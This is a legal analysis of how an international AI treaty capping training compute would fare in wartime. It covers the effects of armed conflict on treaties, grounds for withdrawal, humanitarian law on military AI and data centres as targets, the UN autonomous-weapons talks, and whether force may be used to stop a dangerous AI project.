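War between two members would not automatically end an AI treaty, but it would give both of them strong reasons to stop obeying it. If the United States and China were fighting, each would fear that the other was secretly training a better military AI, and neither would want enemy inspectors in its data centres. Negotiators can write the treaty so that its training cap still applies in wartime. If the treaty doesn't mention war, lawyers will have to argue after the fighting starts about whether the cap still applies.

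### What war does to treaties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open what happens to treaties in a war. The most detailed answer is in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011). Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between a state at war and a neutral one. The Commission chose not to presume that treaties continue, because it wasn't sure that existing law supported such a presumption. Many lawyers once thought that war cancelled treaties between enemies, and a British court in 1817 called treaties "perishable things" that do not outlast the first hostilities.

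If a treaty has a clause about war, that clause applies. If it doesn't, lawyers interpret the text in the ordinary way under Article 5. If that doesn't settle the matter, they consider the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and the war's scale, intensity and duration, under Article 6.

An annex lists twelve kinds of treaty that probably continue at least in part during a war. They include treaties on humanitarian law, human rights, the environment and borders, but not arms control treaties. An AI treaty might qualify as another kind on the list, a "multilateral law-making treaty", which sets general rules for its parties' future conduct. The provisions creating its agency and tribunal would also resemble two other listed kinds, the founding treaties of international organisations and treaties on settling disputes peacefully.

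However, these are only presumptions, and much of the evidence about law-making treaties dates from the 1940s and concerns technical subjects such as air navigation and the post. The US Supreme Court said in 1929 that war annuls political treaties, such as alliances. A treaty between rivals to cap a strategic technology looks fairly political.

The 2011 articles also have less authority than the Commission's articles on state responsibility. Caflisch recounts in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* that the UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and in 2014 put off deciding their final form. The Commission admits that evidence of state practice is hard to find.

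### The United States and China at war

Suppose the AI treaty doesn't mention war, and the United States and China go to war while a hundred other members, including Brazil, stay neutral. Inspections between the two enemies would almost certainly stop.

It is less clear what would happen to the training cap. In 1948 the American government took the view that the Second World War had stopped non-political multilateral treaties from operating between enemies but not with neutral countries. A country can apply a postal treaty this way by delivering a neutral's letters and not the enemy's. But it can't lift a training cap for one country alone. If the United States were at war with China and trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, it would break the 10²⁴ cap it still owed to a neutral Brazil, even if it no longer owed the cap to China.

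A country that was attacked would have a better argument. Article 14 allows a state acting in self-defence to suspend a treaty, but not to end it, to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with defending itself. The Commission does not rule out suspending it towards neutral states too. An attacked government could say that it needed a larger model to defend itself, and nobody could make it wait for a court to agree. But according to the commentary, this right does not override provisions designed to apply in war, such as those in the Geneva Conventions. A training cap that expressly applied in wartime should have the same protection.

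Article 15 prevents an aggressor from ending or suspending a treaty because of the war it started, if doing so would benefit it. But the rule depends mainly on the UN Security Council to identify the aggressor, and the United States and China can each veto such a finding. In a war between them, each would accuse the other of aggression, and both might then ignore the cap.

A government that wanted to suspend the treaty would at least have to notify the other parties, which could object. It might lose the right to suspend if it kept complying after the war's effects on the treaty were clear. Its duty under customary law to prevent harm to neutral countries would continue whether or not it suspended the treaty. Unlike a terminated treaty, a suspended one can resume after the war without a new agreement.

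### Leaving because of a breach or changed circumstances

The parties might also suspend or end the treaty on grounds that don't depend on war. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach is an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run above the cap would surely qualify. The other parties could then agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changed every party's position, any innocent party could suspend its own obligations altogether.

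This last option fits a training cap well, but it means one party's cheating could release everyone. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, suspended its own obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the charge but suspended the treaty too, and the treaty ended six months later. An AI treaty should require parties to take an alleged breach to its agency before they suspend any obligations.

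Article 62 allows a party to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a party to an AI treaty might meet these conditions if a non-party gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties had.

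That would be a natural reason to want to leave, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Article 62. Parties that had agreed to a chip ban aimed at non-parties could hardly claim they hadn't foreseen a non-party catching up. The change would also make obeying the cap a greater disadvantage without altering what the cap required. The International Court of Justice has interpreted the article strictly. Hungary tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge. In 1997 the Court rejected all three grounds.

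Most governments would therefore prefer a withdrawal clause. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. A war over an island might not count as related to AI. The departing state would also have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during those twelve months, which no government is likely to do during a war.

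Finke recommends four months' notice, because a frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build and the parties would need time to stay ahead of a non-party. But a government planning a war could give notice four months before it attacked.

### "Never under any circumstances"

The parties to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make or use chemical weapons. This wording rules out exceptions for war, self-defence and retaliation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but many countries joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind.

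Even so, a state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter. Withdrawal takes a year, and a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until it no longer is. An AI treaty could combine the two approaches:

> The training limits apply under all circumstances, including armed conflict and self-defence. During an armed conflict between Parties, inspectors from neutral Parties shall replace those from the opposing side. No withdrawal takes effect while the withdrawing Party is engaged in an armed conflict with another State.

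This clause would not stop a government from breaking the cap if it was convinced a bigger model would win the war. But a government might also break the cap because it feared the enemy already had, and neutral inspectors could help ease that fear.

### What humanitarian law requires of military AI

States made humanitarian law for wartime, so it would continue to apply whatever happened to the AI treaty. Humanitarian law limits how an army may use an AI model in an attack, but not how large a model the army may train.

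No general rule bans AI weapons as such. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the basic principles of humanitarian law apply to every kind of weapon, including future ones. Three rules matter most for AI:

- **Distinction.** An army may attack only fighters and military objectives. A system that can't tell a farmer with a shovel from a soldier with a rifle can't lawfully choose targets in a village, though it might be lawful against warships on the open sea.
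- **Proportionality.** An army may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but a commander still has to judge how many deaths would be excessive.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

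In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane argues that the military use of AI currently clearly violates humanitarian law. Her example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. She cites a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers often spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike. Israel's army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its software only helps analysts.

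If the magazine's account is accurate, such brief checks are very hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets. But the account covers one army's practice and doesn't show that military AI is unlawful in general. Civilian deaths alone don't prove a violation either, because attackers are judged on what they could reasonably have known beforehand.

Parties to the First Additional Protocol must also review new weapons under Article 36. This review suits an artillery shell better than software that changes every month, because a review of the March version may not be valid for the June version. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough they were. A company's general-purpose model also needs no review until an army considers using it to fight. An AI treaty could require parties to repeat the review after every major update and to give the agency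 a summary.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, need rules of their own. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards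 whether it should be binding.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted in its closing statement the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes governments that are open to negotiating binding rules as well as those that support them.

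Those governments could negotiate without the objectors. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs left the same forum and concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. This approach would work better for autonomous weapons than for a training cap, because a country that gives up an indiscriminate weapon protects some civilians even if others keep theirs.

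An AI treaty should therefore leave the rules on autonomous weapons to these talks. But its training cap must cover military models, or a government could avoid the cap by moving a project to its defence ministry.

### The right to life in wartime

In the nuclear weapons case, some governments told the International Court of Justice that using such weapons would violate the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Others replied that the Covenant was meant for peacetime. The Court held that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that humanitarian law, as the more specific law (*lex specialis*), determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier in battle normally doesn't violate the right to life, but one who deliberately shoots a civilian does.

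The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similar approach in General Comment 36. It adds that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless they have established that using them would comply with the right to life.

Humanitarian law can guide the interpretation of the right to life only on matters it regulates. It has detailed rules on attacks but none on how a government should supervise an AI laboratory at home. If the United States let a company carry out a reckless training run during a war, the government couldn't defend itself by citing the law on targeting. Its ordinary duty to protect Americans from foreseeable threats would still apply, since the Covenant doesn't let states suspend the right to life even in an emergency. A court would probably make some allowance for the pressures of war when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

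### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Most states accept this definition as customary law.

A data centre that runs an army's targeting software is a lawful target, even if a private company owns it, but one that serves only banks and a public chatbot is not. Many commercial data centres could do both kinds of work, and the military use can make them military objectives. The attacker must still consider the civilians inside the building and those who depend on it, such as patients whose hospital would lose its records. If a cyber operation could cut off the army's service without destroying the building, the attacker may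 have to choose that instead.

A training run is a harder case because an unfinished model does nothing on the battlefield. The word "purpose" covers intended future use, so a model that an army had ordered for next month's offensive could make the data centre a target. If the model was a year from completion and the army might never use it, the military advantage of attacking would be too speculative. The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil sold to pay for weapons. On that view, a data centre might be a target because of the money it earns. Many other states and lawyers reject this view.

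Being dangerous to humanity does not make something a military objective. If a civilian company were about to build superintelligence, its data centre would be a civilian object unless it contributed to military action. An attacker would need evidence that the government in question planned to take over the system and use it as a weapon, and could not rely on the argument that any government would do so with a system that powerful.

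A state that wanted to bomb the data centre would therefore have to show both that it had a right to use force and that the building was a lawful target. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not adequately address the second requirement. It calls for parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Humanitarian law is stricter, because it forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires them.

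### Could a treaty protect inspected sites?

Governments would have good reason to worry about declaring their data centres. The agency would have a list of every large cluster of AI chips, and under the draft it would share all its information with the United States and China. If those two countries went to war, each would already know where the other's most valuable computing sites were.

The treaty could forbid attacks on declared civilian sites. The First Additional Protocol already gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because an attack could release water or radiation and kill many civilians. That rule doesn't cover data centres, but the protocol encourages states to agree on additional protection for other dangerous sites. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every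 January since 1992, despite fighting each other during that time.

Inspections alone do not protect a site from attack. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, including some that international inspectors had been visiting for years.

An AI treaty should protect a site only if inspectors confirm that it does no military work, and the protection should end if an army starts using the site. Military data centres would not qualify, and armies that rent computing power from commercial companies would have to move that work into separate buildings, which would be expensive. But humanitarian law already requires states to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible, so the treaty would make an existing duty more specific.

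### May states use force to stop a dangerous AI project?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Some read the text literally and say an attack must have started. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and often cite the case of the *Caroline*. British forces destroyed this American steamer in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Court of Justice has avoided deciding whether an imminent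 attack is enough.

Britain and the United States have argued for a more flexible idea of imminence, which also considers how probable and severe the attack would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it. This version best supports the case for stopping an AI project by force, because if nobody could control a superintelligent system once it existed, the last chance to act might come while a company was still training it.

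But even on this view, there must be an armed attack to prevent. A government that lets a company train a dangerous model isn't planning to attack anyone, and an accident is not an armed attack, however many people it kills. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the project to be imminent, rather than an attack. Their draft allows force when someone "imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at developing superintelligence.

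Supporters of the draft can reply that a rule requiring a country to wait for its own extinction would be absurd. That moral argument is powerful, but a legal rule based on it would be easy to abuse. A government could use the same reasoning to justify bombing a neighbour's virus laboratory, or a rival's data centre that it wanted to destroy mainly for other reasons. The case for self-defence would be much stronger if the government building the system intended it as a weapon and had threatened to use it.

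The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, such as the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, show mainly that powerful states sometimes use force in this way. The American and British governments justified the 1998 bombing under earlier Security Council resolutions, not under a general right to pre-empt weapons programmes. The Council rejected such a right fairly clearly in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had defended as self-defence. The United States voted for the condemnation.

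Another possible justification for using force against a party to the AI treaty is that it agreed to enforcement when it joined. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers dispute whether such consent is still valid if the government objects when force is used. A state that never joined the AI treaty has not consented. The draft would also allow force against a state that had withdrawn, although its consent would have ended with its membership.

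Only the Security Council could clearly authorise force against a non-party that had attacked no one, because it can act against any "threat to the peace". This power would be of little use against a project in the United States or China, because each can veto the Council's resolutions.

Parties could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a way to stop a project without force. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions chips that the treaty's executive council could disable remotely if it couldn't verify how a party was using them. If a state had accepted this in advance, nobody would have to argue that a threat was imminent before disabling its chips. But no government would want an enemy to be able to turn off its data centres during a war, so the treaty should require neutral parties to approve any shutdown.
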